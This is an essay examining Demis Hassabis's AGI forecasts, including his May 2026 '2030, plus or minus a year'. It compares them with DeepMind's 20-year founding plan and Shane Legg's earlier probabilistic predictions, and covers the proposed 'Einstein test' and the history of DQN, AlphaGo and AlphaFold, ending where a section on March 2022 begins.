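# Demis Hassabis's May 2026 forecast of AGI and how it compares with his earlier ones

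## What is being forecast, and how to read a forecast of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with the full breadth of human mental ability. In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, told an audience at Stanford University that he expected AGI around 2030, "plus or minus a year" (transcribed in McDowell 2026). Days later, in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he said 2029 was possible. DeepMind started in 2010 with a 20-year plan, which also points to 2030, so Hassabis may have been restating a very old forecast in May rather than making a new one.

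Hassabis was a chess prodigy who designed video games, took a doctorate in neuroscience and then co-founded DeepMind to build AGI. Google bought the company in 2014. Its best-known systems are AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He is forecasting something his own laboratory is trying to make, so he has unusual knowledge of the work and a stake in how people see it.

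### What Hassabis means by AGI

Hassabis gave a full definition of AGI at Davos in January 2026. He told the journalist Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that it is a system that can show "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all." That includes the rarest ones, so the system must be able to come up with a conjecture, not just solve someone else's, or with a theory of physics on the level of general relativity. In art, it would have to found a new genre, whereas present systems produce pastiche. Hassabis also included physical intelligence, the bodily control that athletes have and robots mostly lack. He treats learning as almost a defining feature too, because he takes "general" to mean able to pick up new knowledge in any domain.

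Kantrowitz objected that a machine with all those talents would count as superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed, because individual humans have done each of these things with human brains. He keeps "superintelligence" for what no human brain could manage, such as thinking in 14 dimensions. His reply works less well for all the talents together than for each one alone, since nobody has been Einstein, Mozart and an elite athlete at once, and Hassabis does want one system to cover all the domains. His target is closer to the best of humanity combined than to any one person, so a forecast for it ought to be later than a forecast for a machine that matches a typical adult.

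Many people in the industry instead define AGI as a system that does economically valuable labour better or cheaper than a human, a definition Perrigo (2025) put to Hassabis in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. Most jobs don't require new theories, so a system could meet this definition by keeping accounts, writing software and answering customers more cheaply than people do. It would still not be AGI by Hassabis's definition if it lacked what he called "hypothesis generation".

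Forecast dates for AGI depend partly on how it is defined. Perrigo mentioned that Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI within Donald Trump's presidency and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought it could come as early as 2026. Hassabis answered that this partly depends on the definition, and that some people had watered theirs down, perhaps to raise money. He runs a competitor to both companies, so he has an interest in saying this, but the definitions do differ, and mathematics shows how much. In the same interview he was "pretty sure" that AI would soon solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions with a million-dollar prize for each, but he gave that less weight. He wanted to see a system that could write an equally interesting list of problems.

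Hassabis's dates from different years are comparable only if his definition of AGI has stayed the same. He insists it has, telling Perrigo that it had been "really consistent all the way through" and Kantrowitz much the same in an earlier interview. The core phrase, all the cognitive capabilities humans have, does recur, but it is less clear whether AGI must include physical intelligence. He said he would "add in" physical intelligence on top of the rest, which could push the date back by years if robotics lags behind the other abilities. When he gave the 2030 figure at Stanford, he described AGI only as "really general artificial intelligence", which leaves open whether it requires physical skills such as a robot playing tennis.

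### Shane Legg's two levels

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its Chief AGI Scientist, sets more than one threshold for AGI. He explains them in Google DeepMind's podcast *The arrival of AGI*, and The Decoder summarises them in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the entire range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Artificial superintelligence goes beyond both.

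Legg also proposes a way to tell when a system counts as AGI. It first has to pass a broad suite of typical human cognitive tasks. Then teams of people with access to every detail of the system look for weak points, and if they find none after months of searching, the system qualifies. The second stage matters because current models are uneven and can do very well on a fixed set of tests but still fail at something a child finds easy.

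Minimal AGI and full AGI are different thresholds, so one person can consistently give a different date for each. Legg gives even odds of minimal AGI by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years after it, which would mean 2031 to 2034 if minimal AGI arrived in 2028. Hassabis's definition corresponds roughly to full AGI, so his 2030 date is comparable to Legg's 2031 to 2034 rather than to Legg's 2028, and it is earlier than Legg's range.

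### The Einstein test

Hassabis has his own proposal for recognising AGI, which he sometimes calls the Einstein test. Train an AI system only on what people knew before one of Einstein's discoveries, and see whether it makes the discovery. The details vary from one telling to the next:

- In January 2025, in remarks that a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, quotes, he asked whether a system could come up with relativity from the information Einstein had. He gave no cutoff year.
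- In April 2025 he told Perrigo that the target was general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, and that the system should have the information Einstein had "in the 1900s".
- In February 2026 The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reported a version with a cutoff of 1911, again with general relativity (1915) as the target. Hassabis was in India that month and spoke on AI and science on the 17th, at an event that the Indian Institute of Science's *Fireside Chat* (2026) transcribes.
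- In a talk from April 2026, Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, he put the cutoff at 1901 and asked for Einstein's work of 1905, including special relativity.

These are different tests, because a machine given only texts up to 1911 would start with much of the groundwork done. Those texts include special relativity and Einstein's first steps towards a theory of gravity, neither of which existed in 1901.

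He has also been inconsistent about what passing the test would mean. In February he said a system that derived general relativity "would be AGI". In April he said only that such systems would be "on the verge" of inventing something truly novel. The April claim fits his own definition better, since passing looks necessary for AGI in his sense but far from sufficient. A machine that rediscovered relativity might still be unable to found a school of painting or control a body, which he also requires. One success could also be luck, so a serious version of the test would need several discoveries from different fields.

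A paper by one of Hassabis's own researchers suggests why the test uses relativity rather than some other discovery. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) separates induction (finding patterns in data), deduction (working out what follows from axioms) and abduction (proposing a new explanation). Zahavy argues that generative AI has mastered induction, is rapidly mastering deduction and has no mechanism for abduction. Einstein had very little observational data to guide him towards general relativity, so finding patterns should not be enough for a machine to get there. If Zahavy is right, the test requires an ability that present systems lack.

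Hassabis often pairs relativity with the question of whether a system could invent Go. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee became famous for its originality, but Hassabis wants more than an original move in an existing game. He told the Y Combinator audience that he would ask for a game that takes five minutes to learn and many lifetimes to master, is beautiful to look at, and can be played in an afternoon, and that he would want the system to come up with Go. He thought the systems of April 2026 could not do this, though he left open that a sufficiently creative person might get it out of them. This test is much harder to mark than relativity. Every modern model has been trained on text about Go, so the answer "Go" would prove nothing, and people would have to play any other game for years to find out how deep it was.

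The relativity test at least has a known answer to check against, and Hassabis said in the same talk that "maybe we should just run that test". The difficulty is keeping later knowledge out of the training data. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the nearest thing to the model this test needs, a language model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) trained on English text from before 1931. They mention Hassabis's 1911 question as one that such models could explore. They filtered the text for anachronisms, but the model still knew some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Later text can get in because old documents carry wrong dates and editors add introductions and footnotes to old books. A single footnote about curved spacetime might be enough to reveal the answer in a relativity test.

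Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more precautions. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notes. In a later stage of training, a model learns to follow instructions from example answers, and answers written by a modern chatbot would bring modern ideas with them. So they accepted only answers made of words from a pre-1913 source passage, plus a few function words such as "the". They then measured the model's surprisal, or how improbable a text is according to the model, on descriptions of 2,344 historical events. Surprisal rose for events after the cutoff, while that of an ordinary modern model stayed fairly flat. This is decent evidence that the cutoff held for world history in general, but the test would not detect a single leaked page of physics. Luo and colleagues concede that removing every leak remains hard.

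Knowledge from after the cutoff date can enter a model even before training begins. *SciTBERT* (2026), a paper on language models for science with strict cutoff dates, describes one route, the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model to read. If engineers build the tokenizer from texts of all periods, its vocabulary will include compact pieces for terms that became common only later, which hints at which words were going to matter. Luo and colleagues avoided this by building their tokenizer from the old texts alone.

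Strict filtering also shrinks a supply of old text that is already small. The 1913 model learned from about 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which a collection of Royal Society papers supplied 0.13%. The corpus is in English, although Einstein published his great papers in German. The resulting model got 27.9% on a hard set of multiple-choice school science questions, barely better than guessing, while a smaller modern model got 51.6%. There is no reason to expect it to find relativity, so its failure would not be evidence about whether machines can be creative. Levine and colleagues think they can gather well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is still far behind the systems Hassabis's forecast is about. The test cannot yet show how close AGI is, because a failure would be uninformative and a success would raise the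 suspicion that later text had leaked into the training data.

### Turning a remark into a window of dates

Hassabis gives most of his forecasts in interviews, and they take different forms. Sometimes he names a date, as when he told the Y Combinator audience that his timeline was "2030 or something like this", and sometimes he gives a range of years ahead. Other forecasters, including Legg, attach a probability to a date. These forecasts are easier to compare if we convert each into a forecast window, the span of calendar dates it implies, counted from the day it was made.

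Adding a forecast's range of years to the date it was made gives a window of dates. "Five to ten years", said in June 2025, means June 2030 to June 2035. Sherwood News' *Google DeepMind's Hassabis* also gives 2030 to 2035 for the forecast Hassabis made that month. The midpoint of that window is the end of 2032.

A forecast given as a number of years depends on its starting date, which is easy to neglect. When Hassabis gave Kantrowitz the same "five to ten years" in January 2026, it meant 2031 to 2036. A forecaster who keeps repeating the same number of years has a rolling horizon, meaning that the predicted date moves later as time passes, while repeating the same calendar year shortens the predicted wait. The years run from the day the forecaster speaks. Stanford published its conversation with Hassabis on 18 June 2026, about a month after it took place. If a remark made in December is printed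 in January, counting from the year of publication can put the predicted date a year too late.

A calendar date with a margin can be read as it stands. "2030, plus or minus a year" gives a window of 2029 to 2031, centered on 2030. (Stanford's automated transcript has "20, 30 plus or minus a year", which could be misread as 20 or 30 years.) "Around 2030" has the same midpoint but no stated range, and it is better to leave the range blank than to invent one.

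Legg's even odds of AGI by 2028 give a median date, the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The other half of the probability could fall in 2030 or in 2060, so a window can't be derived from the median. A median can't be derived from Hassabis's "five to ten years" either, because he attached no probability to it. The midpoint of that range is useful for comparing statements, but Hassabis has not endorsed it as a date. He told Perrigo that he would not be surprised if AGI came sooner than his range, and that "It's like a probability distribution". The ends of his windows are approximate, and people say "five" and "ten" because they are round numbers, so a shift of a few months between two windows is no sign that he changed his mind.

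News reports tend to treat the ends of these ranges as exact. Sherwood News put his May 2026 window at 2029 to 2030, but "plus or minus a year" also includes 2031. Leaving that year out makes the change from his 2025 forecast look bigger than it was.

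## The 20-year plan of 2010 and the calculation behind it

Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, he wrote in a DeepMind post (2019). His business plan had two steps, to "solve intelligence" and then to use it "to solve everything else". The plan confused the British venture capitalists he took it to, he told a Stanford audience in a talk transcribed by McDowell. The first step meant building AGI and, ideally, learning what intelligence is. "Everything else" meant medicine and the big questions of science. He still described the mission in those words in early 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Fortune also attributes a 15-year timeline to him, but it seems to concern the second step rather than the arrival of AGI, because it includes reaching the stars.

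The first step was also supposed to take 20 years. Hassabis explained the figure on the 20VC podcast in April 2026, according to a transcript published by Versolexis. When the host, Harry Stebbings, asked whether AGI was closer than he had once thought, Hassabis said, "Not really". Around the time they started DeepMind, he said, Legg used to write blog posts predicting when AGI would come. By extrapolating trends in computing power and algorithms, Hassabis said, "we predicted it would take around 20 years" from the company's founding. He added that the posts are still online. They roughly support his account, although Legg gave calendar dates for AGI rather than a number of years, and his most likely date was earlier than 2030.

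### Legg's forecast of December 2009

In 2009 Legg was a researcher at the Gatsby Unit, a centre for theoretical neuroscience at University College London. That December he published his forecast in a yearly review of his predictions, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). Fernhout (2009) quoted the main figures to a mailing list on 8 December, under the same title, so we know Legg did not change them later.

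Legg started with hardware, plotting the speed of the world's fastest computers over 50 years, measured in FLOPS (arithmetic operations per second) on a standard test called LINPACK. Supercomputers then under construction extended the line slightly past 2010, and IBM was discussing a machine for 2019 that would reach 10^18 FLOPS. Legg predicted about 10^18 by 2020, and 10^20 before 2030 even if growth slowed. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle to AGI, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. Faster machines would help with that too, because researchers could search more effectively and use less efficient algorithms.

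Legg then went through the algorithms, using the brain as a guide. One was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take. He thought neuroscience already had a decent picture of how the brain does this, and leading experts told him they would understand it within ten years. The hard part was the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He expected neuroscientists working on it to be of little use to AGI for at least five years. He guessed that within ten years machine learning, without help from neuroscience, would produce generative models (models that learn to produce data like what they have seen) powerful enough to do the cortex's job in an AGI. He listed deep belief networks, an early kind of deep learning, among the candidates.

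For the previous ten years, Legg had predicted "roughly human level AGI" in 2025. When he tried to quantify his beliefs, he found that 2025 was his mode, the single most likely year, while his mean was 2028. The probability he gave to dates between 2030 and 2040 pulled the mean up, and he said he had not become more pessimistic. He was 90% confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

Legg chose 2025 by judgment. His trend lines were reasons to think that nothing would block AGI for long, but he did not estimate how many FLOPS an AGI needs and then work out when supercomputers would reach that number. He had also settled on 2025 by about 1999, so the date can't have come from the neuroscience he learned in 2009. Hassabis's phrase about extrapolating "compute and algorithmic progress" makes the method sound more mechanical than it looks in the post.

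Hardware played a bigger part in how Legg imagined AGI arriving. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) summarises a talk he gave to about 50 people in London on Halloween 2009. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would commonly reach a petaflop (10^15 FLOPS), and researchers would have powerful learning algorithms and understand reinforcement learning in the brain fairly well. Many groups would then be building brain-like systems on ordinary machines. The promising ones would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster, and an almost human-level system might suddenly become superintelligent before anyone had a practical theory of how to make it safe.

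Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, a blog post from the same month, reported that computers with 10^18 FLOPS would be "commonplace by 2020". Legg had predicted that speed only for the fastest supercomputers and hoped for a thousandth of it on desktops. Al Fin also combined Legg's mode and mean into a range, "around the year 2025 to 2028", which makes Legg's forecast look far more precise than it was. Al Fin believed that human intelligence is not algorithmic, so faster machines and better algorithms would not automatically lead to it.

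Carl Shulman made a better objection in the comments under Legg's post. He argued that if equally clever people who know the field would give very different dates, Legg needed to explain why they were wrong before he could be 90% sure of an 18-year span. Legg replied that very few people followed all three of neuroscience, AGI design and computing trends, and that the few he had asked roughly agreed with him, though he admitted they were probably a biased sample. Shulman named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, as an expert who disagreed very strongly. Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right," and added that cognitive science was unlikely to help much with AGI.

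Shulman seems to have had the better argument. People who chose the same unusual mix of subjects, probably for the same reasons, tend to agree, so their agreement is weak evidence. If Hassabis was among the people Legg had asked, then the founders' shared belief that AGI would take 20 years was little more evidence than one founder's opinion.

### How the assumptions turned out

In 2022, two years later than forecast, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee became the first supercomputer to pass 10^18 FLOPS on the public LINPACK ranking. That is a small miss for a forecast made more than a decade ahead. The ranking also probably understates the computing power AI researchers had by then, because it measures high-precision arithmetic and they can train models with much less precise numbers.

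In *The Teenies*, Legg (January 2010) expected computers to become about 50 times faster over the coming decade. In the comments, he guessed that hardware able to simulate a system the size of the brain was 15 to 25 years away, which means 2025 to 2035. Hassabis told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2024 that AI had already reached "roughly the right order of magnitude" for the brain's number of synapses and computing power. That would put the hardware slightly ahead of Legg's range. But the comparison is loose, as Hassabis said himself, and nobody knows how much computing power is equivalent to a synapse.

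*The Teenies* also got graphics cards badly wrong. Legg predicted that the market for them would collapse because they would soon be better than consumers needed, though he softened this within days. Graphics processors became a mainstay of AI, and Hassabis mentioned to Patel that Google used them alongside its own chips. Legg had understood their technical promise. When a commenter asked how computers could ever match a brain that runs on 30 watts, he answered that many slow processors working in parallel use far less energy than a few fast ones, and that graphics chips were heading that way.

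Legg's predictions about algorithms are harder to judge. The techniques he named did not become the basis of today's systems, which are built on the transformer, the design behind large language models, invented by Google researchers. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that the transformer's success with language was probably the only scientific surprise of the past 15 years for him. Still, a language model is a generative model of sequences, so Legg arguably predicted the right kind of technique, though not the specific one.

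At the end of 2011 Legg made a forecast that is easier to check. He expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, all of it learned, and the ability to solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019 there were separate systems for each of these abilities. In 2022 DeepMind's Gato combined several of them in one model that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and control a robot arm, though it could not process sound. If Gato counts, the proto-AGI was two to three years late. This and the exaflop machine suggest that Legg was right about the direction but a few years too early. Hassabis's choice of 2030 over 2025 would imply the same.

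### A curve fitted to Legg's figures

At the end of 2011, Legg called his forecast log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve and the waiting time itself has a long tail of late dates. Assuming that shape, his mode and mean are enough to estimate how likely he thought AGI was by any given year. Legg did not give the percentages below, which are reconstructed from those figures.

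Count the wait from the start of 2010, so that 2025 is 15 years away and 2028 is 18. A log-normal curve has two parameters, μ and σ, which are the mean and the standard deviation of the logarithm of the wait:

- mode = e^(μ − σ²) = 15
- mean = e^(μ + σ²/2) = 18

Dividing the mean by the mode gives e^(1.5σ²) = 1.2, so σ is about 0.35 and μ is about 2.83. The median is e^μ, or 16.9 years, which falls late in 2026. The end of 2029 is 20 years from the start, and the logarithm of 20 is 0.48 standard deviations above μ, so 68% of the distribution falls before then. The same calculation gives 77% for the end of 2031, 22 years from the start.

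The fit didn't use Legg's 90% range, so we can check the curve against it. The shortest span that holds 90% of the curve runs from early 2018 to mid-2037, which is close to Legg's range of 2018 to 2036, given that he was rounding to whole years. If he meant a range that leaves 5% at each end, the match is worse, because the curve then gives mid-2019 to early 2040.

Legg gave two more sets of figures in 2011. In a questionnaire for AI experts, he put the chance of human-level machine intelligence at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe. On 31 December he wrote that his forecast was unchanged, with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, again barring something like a nuclear war. The table uses a log-normal curve fitted to each set, starting from the beginning of 2010, 2011 and 2012. The questionnaire curve has a median of 2028 and the spread that best matches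 his 10% and 90% answers.

| Legg's figures | Even odds by | Chance by end of 2029 | Chance by end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2009: mode 2025, mean 2028 | late 2026 | 68% | 77% |
| 2011 questionnaire: 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 | 2028 | 57% | 62% |
| December 2011: mode 2025, mean 2028 | late 2026 | 69% | 78% |

The questionnaire differs from the other sources. Its 90% date is 2050, while the 2009 curve reaches 90% in 2036. Perhaps Legg answered quickly, or was less sure of himself when asked directly about late dates. He can't have held both views exactly, so these percentages are only accurate to within about ten points. Whether "2025" means the start or the middle of the year changes the 2009 results by only two or three points.

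On any of these curves, Legg thought AGI was more likely than not by 2030. "Around 20 years" could be his mean of 18 years, rounded up, or the time in which the founders thought they would probably finish. If they shared Legg's view, they thought the most likely date was 2025, only 15 years away.

### What became of Legg's 2028

In October 2023, Legg told Patel that there was a 50-50 chance of AGI by 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved*, which traces the estimate to his blog in 2011. The 2011 questionnaire does give 2028 as the date for even odds, but in Legg's 2009 and 2011 posts it was the mean. When Patel interviewed Hassabis a few months later, Patel called 2028 Legg's "modal outcome", then said it was maybe his median. The mode and median differ on a skewed curve, and on the one fitted to Legg's 2009 figures they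 are almost two years apart, about the width of the whole window Hassabis gave in May 2026.

Legg most recently restated his forecast on the Google DeepMind podcast, in an episode that Frontier Voices dates to December 2025. He again gave even odds by 2028, but for minimal AGI, which The Decoder reports he thought could be roughly two years away. His target in 2009 had been "roughly human level AGI", and in the 2011 questionnaire he called "human level" a rather vague term. His date is unchanged after 16 years if he meant what he now calls minimal AGI, but has moved into the 2030s if he meant full AGI, which he expects three to six years after minimal AGI. The word "roughly" suggests he meant minimal AGI, though the old posts don't confirm it.

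Someone who repeats a date for 16 years has changed the forecast behind it, even if the target is the same. The 2009 curve put more than 40% of its probability on AGI arriving before the end of 2025. Once those years have passed without AGI, that probability has to move to later dates. If the rest of the curve stays the same, the date with even odds moves to the second half of 2030, and the chance of AGI becomes 44% by the end of 2029 and 60% by the end of 2031. So when Legg said 2028 in December 2025, he was more optimistic than his updated 2009 curve, unless he was forecasting something easier. Hassabis's "2030, plus or minus a year" is very close to the updated curve's date for even odds.

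### A plan, a prediction and what Hassabis remembers

There is good evidence that DeepMind aimed at AGI from the beginning. In August 2010, Hassabis gave a talk beside San Francisco Bay on approaches to building AGI. A profile carried by the Society of Petroleum Engineers describes how he stalled in his opening sentence before he brought himself to say the word. That account of his opening includes the ambition but no date for achieving it.

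His mentions of the 20 years come much later. In early 2024 he told Patel that "we thought of it as a 20-year project" and that it was on track, which he found "kind of amazing" because such projects usually remain 20 years away. He said much the same on Google DeepMind's podcast that year. A 2024 TIME profile also mentions a 20-year plan "culminating in the creation of" AGI, but those are the magazine's words, not a quotation from him. In the 20VC interview of April 2026, he said there was a very good chance of AGI within five years and that "we're pretty much on track".

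All of these recollections are from 14 years or more after the founding, and people tend to remember their old forecasts as better than they were. A pitch document or interview from 2010 to 2014 in which Hassabis himself gave the 20-year figure would remove the doubt, and one may well exist. Without it, the best evidence from the time is that Legg, another founder, had published dates that fit the story before the company started. This does not show that Hassabis had a forecast of his own in 2010, or how confident he was in it.

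His wording has also shifted, from a "project" in 2024 to "we predicted" in 2026. These are different claims, because a founder can plan for 20 years of work, so that investors and staff know how patient to be, without thinking that success by then is likely. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reported that his assessment had not changed since 2010, "when co-founder Shane Legg predicted it would take 20 years". But Hassabis had credited the founders jointly with that prediction, and Legg's posts give 2025 and 2028. It's also hard to test whether a plan is on track without dated milestones. When Hassabis says "on track", he seems to mean only that he still thinks AGI is likely around 2030.

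Hassabis had doubts early on, when DeepMind was starting with Atari video games. The simplest was Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth. DeepMind's system, DQN, received only the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen and had to learn without being told that it controlled a bat. For what felt like six months, though Hassabis says it may have been two, it could not win a point and lost every game 21–0. The company had raised only a couple of million dollars, the founders took no salary and the money was running out. He remembers thinking "maybe we are still 10 years too early. Maybe we're 20 years too early." Then the system won a point, which might have been luck, and soon it was winning whole games.

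A delay of 10 or 20 years would have moved a 2030 date to 2040 or 2050, well past the end of Legg's 90% range. If a few months of failure at Pong could make Hassabis consider that, he was not firmly committed to the 20-year figure at the time. This is also a memory from 2026, but it is unflattering, so he had less reason to improve it. The success at Pong also meant more to the founders than a good score. In the 2011 questionnaire, when asked for a milestone that would put human-level AI within five years, Legg said we would be "getting close" once a machine could learn a really wide range of games from raw perception and transfer its understanding between them. DQN soon learned dozens of Atari games, but it started from scratch on each one, so it did not meet the second condition.

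At Stanford in May 2026, Hassabis said that the broad arcs of the plan had gone "unbelievably well", but he was unhappy about the race between companies. He would have preferred to build AGI in something like CERN, the shared European physics laboratory, and to release specialised systems such as AlphaFold along the way, even if AGI then came "maybe 10 years later". Chatbots ended that idea by making the technology so valuable that companies could speed it up with money and engineering. If the founders' 20-year estimate assumed the slower route, AGI in 2030 would be partly luck, because the race would have made up for time that their own plan would have lost. Legg partly expected this, predicting in *The Teenies* that more groups would start AGI projects, particularly from 2015, and that these would be increasingly mainstream and well funded.

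## What Hassabis said in public from 2011 to 2024

Hassabis seems to have given no public date for AGI before 2015, and when he began to discuss timing, he put it much later than 2030. In *General Purpose Learning Machines*, a short essay for the website Edge, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) complained that some people now thought human-level AI might be just around the corner. "It's not," they wrote. They said solving the remaining problems would take "a generation of talented researchers" with plenty of computing power. A generation usually means 20 to 30 years, which would give 2035 to 2045, though they may have meant a cohort of people rather than a length of time.

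He said similar things in interviews. In September 2015 he told the BBC that people should debate the risks now, "decades before" AI had any power worth worrying about, and that general AI was "still in its infancy" (Ahmed, in *Google's Demis Hassabis*). TweakTown's *Google AI expert believes humans safe from AI dangers* quotes him at around the same time as saying that worrying technology was "many, many decades away". Both remarks are about dangerous AI rather than AGI, so he could have expected AGI by 2030 and thought it would be harmless for years afterwards. But he was more specific in a lecture at the British Museum on 4 November 2015, where he said that "human-level, general artificial intelligence is many decades away" (Bell, 2015, in *Will smart machines out-create us?*). If "many" means at least three, that is 2045 or later.

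The founders' 20-year plan had about 15 years left at that point, so the lecture doesn't fit it if we take him literally. But he may have stressed how far away the danger was to calm his audience, since Stephen Hawking had told the BBC that AI could end mankind and Hassabis kept getting questions about it. Talk of AGI was also bad for a researcher's reputation. Legg recalled in a 2022 podcast, excerpted in *DeepMind: The Podcast—Excerpts on AGI* (2022), that 10 or 12 years earlier the idea had been "lunatic fringe" and people in the field would roll their eyes and walk away. Hassabis could also have organised the company around 20 years of work while privately expecting it to take 30.

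Legg's public wording, at least, was probably more cautious than his real view. He signed the 2015 essay, but he said on that podcast that he had "always felt" the chance of AGI was about 50-50 by "2030-ish". There is no comparable private forecast from Hassabis, and he gave his audience at the British Museum no sign that he was aiming for 2030. Either he expected in 2015 that AGI would arrive after 2030, or he told the public a later date than he believed.

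Android Authority's well-known 2016 headline, *DeepMind CEO: General AI is still decades away*, refers to a forecast by Suleyman, whom the article wrongly calls the chief executive, so it is not evidence of Hassabis's views. Suleyman thought general AI was at least a couple of decades away, which from December 2016 means 2036 or later.

### Learning from pixels and from self-play

When Hassabis gave the 2015 lecture, DeepMind had already built DQN, the system that learned Atari games from the screen. Reinforcement learning had until then mostly handled toy problems such as moving around a small grid, he told the Stanford audience in McDowell's transcript. DQN used a version called Q-learning. For each situation s and action a, the program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect from then on. After each move it shifts that estimate towards

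r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward the program has just received and s′ is the new situation. The maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a number slightly below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. On a small grid, the program can store every estimate in a table. An Atari screen has far too many possible states for a table, so DeepMind trained a deep neural network to estimate Q from the pixels. The system also stored its past experiences and learned from them repeatedly, a technique called experience replay.

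This meant that one design could learn many different games without anyone programming in the rules. Hassabis told the British Museum audience that the system had gone from novice to better than humans at Breakout overnight. But Atari games are easier to learn because they award points often. In Go, the only signal is who won, which comes after a hundred or so moves, any of which might have decided the result. Hassabis explained this difficulty, known as the credit assignment problem, in an interview on the morning after AlphaGo's first win over Lee Sedol in March 2016 (Byford, in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*).

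Go is also too hard for the method that worked in chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined a huge brute-force search with rules that grandmasters helped write. In Go every piece is worth the same, so a rule for who is ahead is very hard to write. Even Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank who was commentating on the match, had trouble counting the score. AlphaGo instead used neural networks to judge positions and pick out promising moves, and searched only from those moves. Hassabis called the networks' part "intuition".

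He told Patel that a traditional chess engine might examine millions of positions for each decision, AlphaGo or its successor AlphaZero tens of thousands, and a human grandmaster a few hundred. A better model of the game therefore reduces the search required. Hassabis thought this held more generally, and in 2024 he still expected AGI to combine a learned model of the world with a planning system that searches through it.

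*Probably the smartest brain in Britain*, a Times Magazine profile (Whipple, 2018), reports that many people had thought humans would stay ahead at Go for another 20 years. Hassabis gave AlphaGo a 50-50 chance of beating Lee. He was also too cautious about how quickly the system could learn without human games. AlphaGo had started by studying them, and he told Byford that it could probably learn entirely by playing itself, though training might take a few months. AlphaZero did this in hours. The same program could also learn chess. Hassabis told Whipple that it would start the day playing at random and be superhuman by tea.

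These results showed that learning systems could beat hand-written ones in very large problems, but they are weaker evidence about AGI because a game has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of rounds. Hassabis accepted this when he told Patel that it can be much harder to specify the right goal for a real-world problem. He gave Byford no date for AGI, but he expected phone assistants to improve subtly within two or three years and to show "a big step change" after four or five years or more. ChatGPT appeared six and a half years after he spoke to Byford, so that forecast was a little early at worst.

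### AlphaFold, and two chances to name a date

Hassabis started the AlphaFold project as soon as he got back from the match in Seoul. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. In fifty years of laboratory work, scientists had found the structures of about 150,000 of some 200 million proteins. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that most people thought it would take at least 10 or 20 years to get enough data and the right algorithms to predict the rest.

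Hassabis thought protein folding resembled Go. A protein has an astronomical number of possible shapes, but the search has a clear objective because a protein tends to settle where its energy is low, and a neural network might learn to narrow down the options. DeepMind won an international prediction contest at the end of 2018, and AlphaFold 2 solved the problem in 2020, according to the biographical note in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). The project took about four years.

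AlphaFold showed that these methods worked outside games, and that specialists could be a decade or more too pessimistic. It is weaker evidence about when a general system will arrive, because it only predicts structures. In 2018 Hassabis told Whipple that "in the medium term" AI could learn to work like a scientist, forming hypotheses and designing experiments, and then make a breakthrough worthy of a Nobel prize. AlphaFold only half fulfilled that prediction. It led to a Nobel prize in 2024, but people had chosen the problem and designed the approach.

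Hassabis had two good opportunities in 2019 to give a date for AGI. One was on DeepMind's podcast, where the mathematician Hannah Fry asked him how he would know when he had built it. He described a system that can do "pretty much" the full range of human cognitive tasks at least as well as people can. This is close to his 2026 definition, although he didn't mention physical skills in 2019. The signs he listed included a Nobel-level discovery, natural conversation and the ability to learn abstract concepts, and he said "we're nowhere near yet".

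He gave no date, but he recalled that in 2010 he had needed an investor willing to wait "10 years, maybe even 20 years". This is an early public hint of the founders' 20-year horizon, which he spelled out five years later, in 2024. The hint is weak because he was describing how patient an investor had to be, and the investor might have been paid back well before AGI.

*From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, which Hassabis (2019) published that December, marked the start of DeepMind's tenth year. It was a natural time to mention the plan, which was almost halfway through, but he wrote only that there was "a long way left to go" and that many grand challenges remained. Much of the post was about a change of leadership and Suleyman's departure, and companies rarely put risky forecasts in such announcements, so we can infer little from the omission about what he believed.

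### March 2022: "the next decade or two"

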